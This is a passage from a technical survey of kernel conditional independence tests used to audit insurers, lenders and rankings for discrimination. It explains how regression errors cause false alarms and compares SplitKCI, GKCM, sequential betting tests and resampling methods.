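| 350 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,648 | 95% | 7% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 17% |
| 28,400 | over 99% | 39% |
| 98,441 | over 99% | 88% |

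The third row has as many records as the insurance data has Californian zip codes, and the last row has as many as it has quotes. With the larger errors, an audit of an innocent insurer across California would almost always lead to an accusation. Even with the smaller errors, an audit that treated all the quotes as independent records would usually lead to one.

Fixed errors also make the statistic more variable. He and colleagues show that its standard deviation under the null hypothesis generally shrinks only like 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the bootstrap does not reproduce this slower decline either. In the case with 0.09 and 1,000 records, the threshold would have to rise from 2.84/n to about 19/n to keep the false alarm rate at 5 percent. An auditor would need to know the errors to make this correction, and could then subtract them instead.

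### How accurate the regressions must be

For the false alarm rate to settle at the chosen level, the bias has to shrink faster than the threshold. He and colleagues conclude that the bias must be o(1/n), meaning that n times the bias tends to zero. In the worked case, the bias is at most the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Shah and Peters similarly require the product of the mean squared errors to be o(1/n) for their generalised covariance measure. This holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 1,648 records, 1/√n is about 0.025, so if the residuals have variance 1, each regression's mean squared error should be well below 0.025.

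Whether an auditor can achieve this depends on how smooth the curves are and how many variables Z contains. For a function of d variables with s derivatives, the mean squared error of the best possible estimator shrinks like

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

in the worst case, as *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* recalls. This is faster than 1/√n only if d is less than 2s. With s = 1 and accident risk as the only conditioning variable, the rate is n^(−2/3), which is fast enough. If the auditor adds traffic density and repair costs, it falls to n^(−2/5). The product of two such errors shrinks like n^(−4/5), which is too slow.

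The KCI test is more demanding because its regressions have to predict a whole feature vector. According to Pogodin and colleagues, the error of a conditional mean embedding in a universal RKHS shrinks at best like m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records, and arbitrarily slowly in the hardest problems. Their bound on the bias shrinks like 1/m in the best case. In the earlier example with β = 1.5 and p = 0.5, the bound shrinks like 1/√m, so a hundred times as much training data makes it only ten times smaller.

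Shah and Peters reasonably see an advantage in reducing the problem to prediction, since statisticians have long experience in choosing regression methods. But an auditor cannot read the squared error of the estimated mean off a validation set. The validation error is the sum of that squared error and the noise variance, and the auditor knows only the sum. In the table, a squared error of 0.01 nearly always led to a false alarm with 98,441 records. If the noise variance is 1, that squared error gives a validation error of 1.01. With 1,648 validation records and normal noise, chance alone moves this figure by about 0.035, so the auditor could not tell it from 1 even if the noise variance were known.

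Shah and Peters demonstrated with simulated data that no sample size is safe. They drew Z from a standard normal distribution and let X and A each equal

exp(−Z²/2) sin(aZ)

plus independent standard normal noise. X ⊥ A | Z holds for every a, but the wave gets harder to learn as a grows. They used the generalised covariance measure with boosted regression trees, and at each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000) they found an a for which the false alarm rate exceeded 5 percent. A regression that misses the wave altogether leaves it in the residuals, and for large a the average product of errors is then about 0.29. The fast wave plays the same part as the thirtieth digit, but an auditor could plausibly meet a slower version of it in real data.

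### Experiments with imperfect regressions

He and colleagues also counted false alarms in their simulations with three variables in Z. X is again a cosine of one coordinate of Z, plus noise, and A is an exponential of one coordinate, plus noise. X and A depend on the same coordinate in the first scenario and on different ones in the second. The auditor has 200 records for the regressions and 200 for the test, uses Gaussian kernels throughout, and chooses the kernel on Z for power. The nominal level is 0.05.

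| | False alarm rate | Rate of missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinate | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Separate coordinates | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The difference follows from the bias formula. When both errors depend on the same coordinate, they are large in the same places, so their products add up. When they depend on independent coordinates, their average product is the product of their averages, which is close to zero. A Gaussian kernel on Z still produces some bias in the second scenario, because it gives more weight to pairs of records with similar values of Z, and each error tends to have the same sign in both records of such a pair.

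These rates come from 100 runs each. A test with a true rate of 0.05 would produce 10 or more false alarms in 100 runs about 3 percent of the time. The evidence for an inflated rate is therefore weaker in the second scenario than in the first, where chance is not a credible explanation. He and colleagues note that the correlated regression errors add to the apparent dependence, so the perfect detection rate in the first scenario is partly due to the same bias that causes the false alarms.

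The test is very sensitive to regression errors in this experiment because their effect depends on their size relative to the noise, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Two errors of 0.03 have a product of 0.0009, which is 0.09 times the noise variance of 0.01, as in the first column of the earlier table. Insurers set premiums by formula, so premiums may follow risk with little noise. A regression that looks excellent by the usual standards could then still be too inaccurate for the test.

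He and colleagues also reran a 2025 experiment by Yi Zhang and others on real images from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age. The experiment tests whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, helps to predict age once the rest of the face is known. In the notation used here, X is the person's age, A is the full photograph, and Z is the same photograph with the region masked. The test is in effect a KCI test with a linear kernel on age, and a neural network predicts age from the masked photograph.

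In the original experiment, the network had first learned to classify objects in ImageNet, a large image collection. The p-values stayed above 5 percent when a facial region was masked, which suggested that the region was not critical for estimating age. He and colleagues then trained the same network from random starting values. Its age predictions were less accurate, and the p-values fell for every region.

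This experiment does not measure a false alarm rate, because nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true. The eyes may well contain information about age that the rest of the face does not, in which case the lower p-values support the correct conclusion. But the photographs and the question were the same in both versions, and the evidence for dependence grew only because the predictions got worse. An auditor who saw only the second set of p-values could not know this.

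### Larger audits and false accusations

A larger sample increases the power of most statistical tests without changing their false alarm rate, but here it can increase both. If a regulator fits the two regressions once, on a pilot sample, and then applies them to every new batch of quotes, the bias stays the same while the threshold keeps falling, so an insurer that prices only on risk will eventually fail the audit. He and Sutherland describe the same danger for tests that rely on an estimated distribution of X given Z. A powerful enough test will detect the error in the estimate, whether its power comes from more records or from a better statistic.

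Fitting the regressions on separate records does not prevent this, so an auditor who gets more data has to use enough of it to improve the regressions.

Poor regressions can also hide discrimination by a company. If A affects X, the average product of the residuals at a given Z is the true conditional covariance plus the product of the regression errors, b_X(Z) b_A(Z), and these two terms can have opposite signs. In the worked case, a true covariance of −0.09 at every value of Z would exactly cancel the product of errors of 0.09, and the test would have almost no power at any sample size.

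## Versions of the test that reduce false alarms

The bias of a kernel test comes from multiplying the errors of two regressions, so an auditor can reduce the bias by making the errors smaller or less alike. The auditor can also accept the errors and raise the test's threshold to allow for them. Researchers have tried all three approaches since 2024, mostly on simulated data, where they know whether conditional independence holds.

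### SplitKCI

Pogodin and colleagues call their version of the test SplitKCI. Like their modified KCI test, it fits the regressions on different records from those it tests. It also splits the training records for X into two halves and estimates the conditional mean of φ(X) separately on each. If μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the two estimates, the residual kernel matrix for X has the entries

⟨φ(xᵢ) − μ̂₁(zᵢ), φ(xⱼ) − μ̂₂(zⱼ)⟩.

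The rest of the statistic stays the same, except that the computer code averages the matrix with its transpose to keep it symmetric.

The benefit is easiest to see with linear kernels on X and A and a constant kernel on Z. If X ⊥ A | Z holds, the bias of the ordinary statistic is then the square of the average product of the two regression errors. This average has a systematic part c, which arises because the ridge penalty flattens the same peaks in every sample, and a random part e, which depends on the noise in the training records for X. The ordinary test squares the sum, and over many training samples

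(c + e)² averages c² + Var(e).

SplitKCI multiplies the values from the two halves instead. Their random parts e₁ and e₂ are independent and average to zero, so

(c + e₁)(c + e₂) averages c².

This requires a separate set of training records for the regression of A on Z. Otherwise the error in that regression would be related to e₁ and e₂.

Splitting does not remove c. Suppose c is 0.05 and e has a standard deviation of 0.08. The ordinary test then has an average bias of 0.0025 + 0.0064 = 0.0089. With half as many records per regression, the auditor needs a stronger penalty, which might raise c to 0.06 and give SplitKCI an average bias of 0.0036. For 1,648 test records, the threshold in this simple case is about 0.0017, so even an innocent insurer's average statistic would exceed it. In any single audit, the random parts also leave some error, positive or negative.

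Pogodin and colleagues prove upper bounds on the bias of both tests. The bounds shrink at the same rate, but the leading constant is 5,185 for the KCI test and 2 for SplitKCI. Pogodin and colleagues doubt that these constants are tight, so the bounds do not show that splitting reduces the bias by a factor of thousands. The proof also explains why halving the training data does so little harm. In the earlier example with β = 1.5 and p = 0.5, the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of training records for X, so halving that number raises the bound by just 19 percent.

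The regression of A on Z also matters more than the regression of X on Z. The operator needs residuals on only one side, so if the regression of A on Z is exact, subtracting any function of Z from φ(X) leaves the operator unchanged. The test can therefore still detect every kind of dependence when the regression of X on Z is crude, as long as the regression of A on Z is accurate. An auditor can use a simple kernel that learns quickly from few records for the regression of X, and put more effort into the regression of A.

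Additional records can help train the regression of A on Z even if they lack X. For example, an insurance auditor may know the accident risk (Z) and minority share (A) of thousands of zip codes but have quotes (X) for only a few hundred. In the example with β = 1.5 and p = 0.5, sixteen times as many such records would halve the bound on the bias.

The simulations support this, within limits. Pogodin and colleagues used 100 test records and 100 training records for X, and increased the training records for A from 100 to 1,000. In the simulation with points on a circle, SplitKCI's false alarm rate approached 5 percent fastest as the training records for A increased, while the KCI test still had too many false alarms. In another simulation, Z was a point whose distance from the origin jumped in certain directions, and X and A depended only on its direction. Neither test reached 5 percent with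 Gaussian kernels. When leave-one-out validation could also choose a kernel that ignores distance, SplitKCI reached 5 percent but the KCI test did not. With 40 variables in Z, no kernel test kept false alarms to 5 percent.

SplitKCI loses a little power. In a simulation where only squared noise linked X and A, both kernel tests detected the dependence well, whereas the GCM of Shah and Peters almost never did. Both kernel tests missed the dependence slightly more often as the training sets grew. The bias had raised their rejection rates, so some of their apparent power at small sample sizes came from bias rather than sensitivity.

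### Replacing ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression needs a suitable kernel on Z, and finding one takes many computationally intensive attempts. The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure (GKCM) of Bergen and colleagues works with any method that can predict a feature vector. They mainly use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

A decision tree divides the records into groups by asking questions about Z, such as whether accident risk is above $200. At each step it chooses the question that most reduces the variance of the features within the groups. For a group of records, this variance is

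average of k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs,

so a computer can calculate it without writing out the features. For loan decisions with the equal-label kernel, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of approvals and refusals. A group with five approvals and five refusals has a variance of 0.5. If a question about income separates it into one group with four approvals and one refusal and another with one approval and four refusals, the variance in each is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32.

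To predict φ(X) at a new value of Z, each tree averages the features of the training records in the matching group, and the forest averages over the trees. The auditor does this for X and for A, subtracts the predictions, centres the residuals, and computes

T = n ‖(1/n) Σᵢ ûᵢ ⊗ v̂ᵢ‖²,

where ûᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the two residuals of record i. The threshold comes from a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, as in the KCI test.

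The guarantee is uniform, like that of the GCM, and so stronger than the KCI test's. Apart from some technical conditions on the residuals, it requires n E_X E_A to tend to zero uniformly over a class of null distributions, where E_X and E_A are the average squared errors of the two estimated conditional means at the observed values of Z. The auditor can use the same records for the regressions and the test. Overfitting still increases E_X and E_A, because they measure the distance from the true conditional means. Bergen and colleagues do not prove which classes of distributions meet these conditions, so an auditor who uses a forest has to assume that it is accurate enough.

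Unlike the KCI test, GKCM has no kernel on Z in its statistic. It tests only the average conditional covariance of the features, so it can miss dependence that the KCI test can detect. Like the GCM, it would pass the lender with two branches. Bergen and colleagues left the kernel out because its weights can amplify regression errors.

The experiments compared GKCM with forests to six other tests on samples of 500 to 2,000 records and seven variables in Z, running each setting 100 times. In three settings where X ⊥ A | Z held, GKCM's false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent at every sample size, while every other test had clearly too many false alarms in several settings or sample sizes. In the fourth, where the same sine wave drove X and A, GKCM's rate started too high and approached 5 percent as the sample grew, while most of the other tests kept rejecting conditional independence even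 with 2,000 records. With 100 runs, a true rate of 5 percent produces one to nine false alarms about 95 percent of the time, so these results can't rule out a modest excess.

Much of the advantage over the kernel tests disappears with a little tuning. In the main comparison, the ridge regressions used a kernel width set by the median rule and a fixed penalty. When Bergen and colleagues chose only the penalty by leave-one-out validation, the kernel tests' false alarm rates came close to 5 percent in two of the four settings and were only slightly too high in a third, but the tests lost power. They still did poorly on the shared sine wave, because no penalty can make up for a kernel that is much too wide. With different forest settings, the projected covariance measure, a test that looks for changes in the average of X, did best of all on the sine wave.

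GKCM with forests had below-average power against a small linear effect, where the GCM is hard to beat. It matched or exceeded the other tests in two settings with nonlinear effects. In one of these, X changed only the spread of A, so the covariance was zero between the ordinary residuals but not between their nonlinear features.

### Thresholds that allow for regression error

Another approach is to work out how wrong the regressions could be and reject only if the observed difference is larger. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, do this for comparisons between two groups. The auditor fits a separate regression of X on Z in each group, giving predictions f₁(z) and f₂(z), and needs error bounds B₁(z) and B₂(z) for them. The test rejects at z if

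‖f₁(z) − f₂(z)‖ > B₁(z) + B₂(z).

If both groups have the same true conditional mean at z and both bounds hold, each prediction is within its bound of that mean, so the two predictions differ by at most the sum of the bounds. A false alarm can therefore occur only if one of the bounds fails. If each bound has probability 0.975 of holding simultaneously at all values of Z, the probability of a false alarm anywhere is at most 0.05, at any sample size.

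The test compares average premiums if the regression predicts X itself, and whole distributions if it predicts φ(X) and the kernel is characteristic. It returns a set of values of Z where the groups differ. For example, an auditor could report that an insurer charges the groups differently only in zip codes with a risk above $250.

For kernel ridge regression, the bound at z is a factor β times a function σ(z), which is small where there are many records near z and large where there are few. When X is a single number, the factor is

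β = S + (ρ/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)),

where K is the kernel matrix of Z in the group, λ the ridge penalty, δ the allowed probability of failure and ρ a bound on the size of the noise. S is a bound on the RKHS norm of the true conditional mean, and it covers the systematic error that the penalty causes. It also explains how the test escapes the impossibility theorem. A conditional mean that depends on the thirtieth decimal place of Z lies outside the RKHS or has an enormous norm, and the auditor has assumed that this is not the case.

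The bound holds even if the auditor uses earlier quotes to decide which zip code to query next. Most tests don't allow this because they assume independent records.

The guarantee reduces the test's power, as a simple case shows. With a constant kernel, Z plays no role and the test compares two group averages. If there are 100 records per group, S = ρ = λ = 1 and δ = 0.025, then β is about 4.46, σ is about 0.10, and the test rejects only if the estimated averages differ by more than 0.89. An ordinary test for normal data with standard deviation 1 rejects if they differ by more than 0.28. The bound-based test needs about 1,200 records per group to reach that threshold. The auditor must also supply S and ρ, which can't be determined from the data, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the values supplied are too small.

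Massiani and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap in practice, which keeps the form βσ(z) but estimates the factor β by resampling. In an example with 25 records per group, the bounds were much tighter. In their simulations with 100 records per group, the bootstrap version kept the false alarm rate within the chosen level, and its error rates were similar to those of an existing test that was given the true noise distribution. The bootstrap version was better than that test at finding differences confined to rarely sampled values of Z, because it does not average over all records. But the bootstrap is a heuristic and lacks the finite-sample guarantee that motivated the method.

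### Testing by betting

A regulator who supervises an insurer receives new quotes every month and wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values do not allow this, because an auditor who repeats a 5 percent test on all the data so far, after each of ten equal batches, raises a false alarm about 19 percent of the time, even if each test is valid on its own. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids the problem, but customers may be overcharged for years before the test takes place. A sequential test lets the auditor look after every batch and stop at any time.

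He and Sutherland construct such a test by letting the auditor bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose an auditor looks for pairs of loan applicants with the same income, one from the majority group and one from the minority group, where the lender approved only one of the two. If decisions are independent of group given income, the approved applicant is equally likely to come from either group. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, for each pair, bets half of the current wealth that the approved applicant is from the majority group. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

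In general, the wealth after round t is

W_t = W_{t−1}(1 + λ_t V_t),

where λ_t is the fraction staked and V_t is the payoff, here +1 or −1. The auditor must choose the bet before seeing the new data, and V_t must never fall below −1, so that the wealth cannot become negative. If the average payoff under the null hypothesis is zero or less, whatever happened before, the expected wealth after the next round is never above the current wealth. A process with this property is a supermartingale.

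By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average final wealth is at most 1. Wealth is never negative, so if the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, the average would exceed 1. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis at a wealth of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate within 5 percent, no matter how long the audit continues.

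In the loan example, eight wins in a row bring the wealth to 25.6 and lead to rejection. If the majority applicant is the approved one in 80 percent of pairs, the wealth typically grows by about 20 percent per pair and reaches 20 after about 16 pairs. If the lender is fair, the wealth typically shrinks. Staking all the wealth on one pair would be a mistake, because a single loss would end the test.

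### The sequential KCI test

Exact pairs are rare when Z is continuous, so He and Sutherland derive the payoff from the KCI statistic. For two records, let h be the product of three numbers: the inner product of their residual features for X, the same for A, and the kernel on Z. When a new batch arrives, U is the average of h over all pairs of an old and a new record, and S is its average over all pairs of old records. The raw payoff is

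U/(S + ε),

with a small ε > 0 to avoid division by nearly zero. If the auditor knows the conditional means and X ⊥ A | Z holds, U averages to zero. If conditional independence fails, U and S both approach the squared norm of the operator, so the payoff approaches 1.

Without dividing by S, even an auditor who staked everything would need about 3,000 rounds to reach a wealth of 20 when the dependence is weak, with a squared norm of 0.001. Dividing by S also magnifies the noise in the payoff, so weak dependence still takes longer to detect than strong dependence.

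The raw payoff can fall below −1, and cutting it off there raises its average by limiting the largest losses. If the payoff is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average rises to 0.083. An auditor who always staked half their wealth would then have an expected wealth of about 59 after 100 rounds against an innocent company. To prevent this, the test subtracts a shift γ before the cut-off, just large enough to bring the resulting average back to zero (0.10 in this example). In practice, the test estimates the standard deviation from the preceding batch and treats the payoff as normal with mean zero.

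The test uses each batch first as test data, then to estimate the shift, and then adds it to the training data for the regressions. The regressions therefore improve throughout the audit, unlike regressions that a regulator trains once on a pilot sample. The test also uses past data to choose the kernel on Z and the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest.

Regression errors still give the payoff a nonzero average under the null hypothesis, which the shift ignores. He and Sutherland prove that if the average payoff in round t is at most U_t, the false alarm rate over T rounds is at most

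α exp(Σ λ_t U_t).

With stakes of 0.5 and an average payoff of 0.02, the bound is 8 percent after 50 rounds but exceeds 100 percent after 300, which makes it useless. The formula for U_t contains the product of the two regression errors, as in the ordinary test. It also contains two terms, for the normal approximation and the estimated standard deviation, that do not shrink as the training data grow. With the values used in the experiments, ε = 10⁻⁶ and batches of 20 records, one of these terms is 10¹¹ times a constant. The theorem therefore identifies what causes excess false alarms but gives no usable limit on their rate.

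The evidence for the method comes from experiments, most of which consist of 100 runs. He and Sutherland compared it with three earlier betting tests that generate artificial values of X from its distribution given Z. When that distribution was known, all four tests controlled false alarms on normally distributed data with 19 variables in Z. When they had to estimate it as the data arrived, some of the earlier tests raised too many false alarms, while sequential KCI remained stable and soon reached high power. The hardest simulation had three variables in Z: one influenced X, another influenced A, and the third influenced the dependence between them. The other tests missed the dependence or raised far too many false alarms, while sequential KCI detected it with what He and Sutherland call "reasonable" control of false alarms.

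A simulation of a moving rat's brain was used to compare tests of whether the activity of 100 cells that respond to head direction was related to that of 100 other cells once the rat's position and direction were known. Sequential KCI had high power and few false alarms. One earlier test also controlled false alarms but took much longer to detect the dependence.

In another experiment, with pictures of simple shapes, X was the type of shape, A the full picture and Z a cropped part of it. When the crop contained the whole shape, the full picture added no information about its type, yet the earlier tests soon rejected conditional independence in nearly every run. Sequential KCI did so much less often. The comparison is not entirely fair to the earlier tests, which all had to model the type of shape as normally distributed given the crop.

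In long runs under the null hypothesis, most false alarms came early, when the regressions had little training data. An auditor could therefore collect more data before placing the first bet. In one simulation, adding 0.1 to the shift also reduced false alarms, with almost no loss of power.

The theory assumes that all records come from the same distribution. If an insurer changes its pricing formula during the audit, the regression of premiums on risk becomes outdated. An accurate regression of minority share on risk would limit the resulting bias, which depends on the product of the two regressions' errors.

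### Several attributes at once

*A Kernel-Based Test for Multi-Way Conditional Independence*, from November 2026, concerns a different problem: whether three or more variables are all independent of one another given Z. For a loan decision X, sex A₁ and race A₂, this is equivalent to two conditions,

X ⊥ (A₁, A₂) | Z and A₁ ⊥ A₂ | Z.

The test adds up the squared norms of the corresponding operators and uses a gamma approximation for the threshold.

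Only the condition on X matters for fairness, and it covers disparities that affect a combination of attributes, such as a lower approval rate for Black women only. The condition on A₁ and A₂ concerns the population, so if sex and race are related among applicants with the same income, the multi-way test can reject even though the lender treats everyone alike. An ordinary KCI test with the pair (A₁, A₂) as the protected attribute is therefore normally the better choice. The multi-way test becomes relevant if the auditor sends out fictitious applications with randomly assigned sex and race, since the attributes are then independent by design.

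Applied to 6,000 blood cells, the test found strong dependence among the activity of three groups of genes given technical factors (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁵), but it detected no dependence when Z also included cell type (p = 0.74). With two variables, its statistic is the original KCI statistic, so its theory is useful there too. The paper derives the null distribution when conditional means are estimated without data splitting, a derivation that Zhang and colleagues had only sketched. The proof requires smooth conditional means and a kernel on Z whose eigenvalues shrink like a power of their rank. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel, the most common choice, usually shrink faster, so the proof does not cover that kernel.

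### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What the auditor needs | Guarantee on false alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitKCI | Separate records for testing and for each regression; an accurate regression of A on Z | Rate tends to the level if the training sets grow much faster than the test set | Slightly less power; fewer records for each task |
| GKCM | Any two regressions whose errors have a small enough product | Uniform in large samples, wherever the regressions are that accurate | Misses disparities that cancel across Z |
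| Bound-based test | Two groups; limits on the noise and on the norm of the conditional means | Holds at every sample size | Very low power, or no guarantee with the bootstrap |
| Sequential KCI | A stream of independent records from one distribution | Holds at any stopping time with known conditional means and an exact shift; otherwise the excess can grow with each round | Early false alarms while the regressions are poor |
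| Multi-way test | Attributes that are independent of one another given Z | Rate tends to the level under smoothness assumptions | Rejects if the attributes are related |

We can't rank these methods by their published error rates, because the researchers used different data and competitors. For a single audit of a few thousand records, the main choice is between SplitKCI and GKCM. If the 1,648 Californian zip codes were split evenly, SplitKCI would have 412 for the test and 412 for each of the three regressions, whereas GKCM would use all 1,648 for both the regressions and the test. GKCM is more attractive if the auditor doubts that 412 records are enough to learn how premiums and minority shares vary with risk. SplitKCI is more attractive if the insurer might favour different groups at different levels of risk. The auditor can also combine the two ideas, since SplitKCI allows any function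 of Z, including a random forest, in place of the ridge regression for X.

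## Auditing a classifier or a ranking

Suppose a regulator audits a bank's credit model, which scores each applicant. The bank normally lends to those who score above a cut-off, but for a trial period it lent to everyone, so the regulator knows who repaid. The conditioning variable Z mostly determines how hard the audit is. If Z is repayment, a yes-or-no outcome, the regulator can use a permutation test without regression. If Z is continuous, like income or accident risk, the regulator needs the KCI test or another method that models how X or A varies with Z.

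### The steps

1. Choose X, A and Z, and fix the level of the test before seeing any results. The score is a better choice for X than the decision, because parity of the score carries over to every cut-off.
2. Collect records that the bank did not use to train the model. A flexible model can memorize the outcomes in its training data, so it makes few errors there for any group, and a disparity may appear only among new applicants.
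3. Check that both groups occur across the range of Z.
4. Fit the regressions of X and A on Z using one part of the records. Then sort the other records into about ten ranges of Z and average the residuals in each. An average several standard errors from zero means that the regression has missed a trend.
5. Run the test on the records that the regressions did not use.
6. Repeat the whole procedure on data in which parity holds by construction.
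7. Report the p-value together with the gaps between groups at different values of Z, their margins of error, and the range of Z that the audit covers.

The third step matters because people without counterparts in the other group contribute little information. If a share p of the people at some income belongs to the minority group, the variance of A there is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the groups are evenly mixed and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. So if every income level is split 90 to 10 one way or the other, 1,000 records give about as much information about a constant gap as 360 records with evenly mixed groups.

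In the sixth step, the auditor estimates the distribution of A given Z and replaces everyone's attribute with a random draw from it, leaving X and Z unchanged. The fake attribute satisfies X ⊥ A | Z, so a test at the 5 percent level should reject in about 5 percent of the fake data sets. With 500 of them, the observed rate would typically fall between 3 and 7 percent by chance alone. A rate of 15 percent would mean the regressions are too crude or the threshold is too low. The auditor can also add a known gap to the fake data, such as by lowering one group's scores by five points, and count how often the test detects it.

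This check can be too optimistic. If the real share of minority applicants jumps at some income but the estimated share rises smoothly, the fake attribute is easier to learn than the real one. The test's false alarm rate could then be close to the intended level on the fake data but too high on the real data.

### When Z takes few values

If Z is repayment, equalized odds means that score and group are independent both among people who repaid and among people who defaulted. The auditor can get an exact test by shuffling the group labels within each outcome, as with the two risk classes of zip codes.

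For example, suppose 40 applicants repaid, 20 from each group, and the model would have approved 16 in one group and 10 in the other. If we assign the 26 approvals at random among the 40 people, a gap of at least six approvals in either direction occurs with probability 0.096, so the auditor cannot reject parity at the 5 percent level, even though the approval rates are 80 and 50 percent.

To cover both outcomes, the auditor can add the squared gap among repayers to the squared gap among defaulters and shuffle within both outcomes at once, which gives a single exact test. Running two separate 5 percent tests and rejecting if either does would raise the false alarm rate to almost 10 percent. If X is a score, a kernel is still useful for the statistic, because HSIC with a Gaussian kernel can detect that one group's scores are more spread out. Shuffling keeps the test exact, and the auditor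 can leave out the regressions on Z.

Tests for three categorical variables have existed since the 1950s, but Romano, Bates and Candès (2020) point out in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* that they have useful power in samples of realistic size only when there are very few categories. For example, splitting 400 applicants by four racial groups and ten income bands leaves an average of ten in each cell. The Mantel–Haenszel test, one of these methods, also adds up signed gaps across the levels of Z, so it would pass the lender that favours opposite groups at its two branches.

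When Z is continuous, auditors often fit a linear model of X on Z and A and check whether the terms involving A are zero. Romano and colleagues warn that this test may not control false alarms unless X is linear in Z.

### Resampling the protected attribute

The fair dummies test of Romano and colleagues replaces the approximate null distribution of the KCI test with artificial attributes. The auditor splits the held-out records in two and uses one half to train a model r that predicts X from A and Z. On the other half, the auditor computes the average squared error t of this model. The auditor then draws new attributes from the distribution of A given Z, recomputes the error as t₁, and repeats this K times. If the real attributes carry information about X beyond Z, the model predicts better with them than with the artificial ones, so t is unusually small. The p-value is

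(1 + number of k with tₖ ≤ t) / (K + 1).

If the auditor knows the distribution of A given Z, the p-value is valid at every sample size, even when r is poor, because under the null hypothesis the real attributes are one more draw, as in a permutation test. A poor r only reduces the test's power.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate that distribution. For two groups, Romano and colleagues estimate the density of Z in each group and apply Bayes' rule. An error in this estimate can raise the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated joint distributions of all the attributes in the sample. This bound is loose in large samples. If each of 1,000 applicants has a 50 percent chance of belonging to the minority and the auditor's estimate is 52 percent, the distance is about 0.47.

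In one simulation, 90 percent of the people belonged to a majority group. An ordinary linear model had a root-mean-square error of 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority, and the test gave p = 0.001. A model trained to satisfy equalized odds had errors of 3.41 for the majority and 3.31 for the minority, with p = 0.476. The minority's error fell, but the overall error rose from 2.40 to 3.40.

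Another simulation shows that withholding A from a model does not guarantee equalized odds. Romano and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network without A, and its error was 1.02 for the majority and 1.66 for the minority (p = 0.001). A network with A as an input and a penalty for violating equalized odds had errors of 1.06 and 1.05 (p = 0.402). A network with the same penalty but without A had errors above 1.2 for both groups.

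Romano and colleagues also applied the test to real data on medical spending (15,656 people), violent crime (1,994 communities) and nursery school applications (12,958). Ordinary models had small p-values, while most models trained for equalized odds had p-values spread between 0 and 1. These high p-values are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the training settings on the full data sets, partly so that the models would pass this test. They acknowledge that the results are still somewhat optimistic. An outside auditor can avoid this problem by using records that the developer has never seen.

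Estimating A given Z becomes difficult when A combines several attributes, such as race, sex and age. Lai and Guan avoid this with inverse conditional permutation. They shuffle the existing attributes but give each order π a probability proportional to

∏ᵢ q(a_π(i) | zᵢ),

where q is a conditional density. By Bayes' rule, each factor equals q(zᵢ | a_π(i)) p(a_π(i)) / p(zᵢ). The products of the p terms are the same for every order, so they cancel, and the auditor only needs to model Z given A. That is an ordinary prediction problem if Z is a single number, whatever types of attributes A contains.

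For example, suppose Z is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The sample has two people, one from the first group with z = 0 and one from the second with z = 2. These z values are e⁻² times as likely with the group labels swapped, so the method swaps the labels with probability 0.12, compared with 0.5 for a plain shuffle.

Lai and Guan compared both directions of modelling with the true permutation probabilities in simulations with 200 records. Modelling Z given A came much closer as the number of attributes grew. The p-value is still only as accurate as the estimated density. Their printed formula also contains a slip. It counts the shuffled copies whose statistic is at or below the observed one, which is right for a prediction error but wrong for their dependence measure, where large values indicate a violation.

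### Opaque rankings

An outsider who audits a ranking often sees only the final order, not the underlying scores, and cannot submit test cases. The positions also depend on one another, since one applicant can move up only if another moves down. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Condor for this situation. Here X is a person's position, A is one or more protected attributes, and Z is the task-relevant attributes, such as grades in a ranking of students.

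Condor begins like the KCI test, with residual kernel matrices for X and A. It converts them into squared distances, Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, and centres them so that all rows and columns of the resulting matrices D_X and D_A sum to zero. The result is the Protected Attribution Score,

PAS = Σᵢⱼ (D_X)ᵢⱼ (D_A)ᵢⱼ / (‖D_X‖ ‖D_A‖),

which lies between 0 and 1. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as a distance correlation. The conversion to distances makes no real difference, however, because centring removes the terms Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ and leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix. The score is thus a kernel covariance statistic divided by the largest value that matrices of that size could give.

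A p-value depends on both the strength of a dependence and the number of records, and a raw kernel statistic changes with the scale of the kernel. An effect size from 0 to 1 lets an auditor compare the influence of sex and race on the same ranking, or the same ranking before and after a correction. Ferrara and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different data sets, because the score also depends on the scale and variance of the data. The score can also make a dependence look deceptively small. With linear kernels and single variables, it equals the squared correlation of the residuals, so a correlation of 0.1 gives a score of 0.01, and halving a small bias divides the score by four.

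A sample score is above zero even when parity holds, so Condor also calculates a p-value. It fits a model of A given Z, draws 1,000 artificial sets of attributes, and counts how many give a score at least as large as the observed one. The ranking stays fixed throughout, so the dependence between positions does not invalidate the test. The formula can return a p-value of exactly 0. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, as in the fair dummies test, would prevent this.

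Ferrara and colleagues prove that the population score is zero under parity. The score can also be zero without parity, because Condor does not attach a kernel on Z to X, so disparities of opposite sign can cancel.

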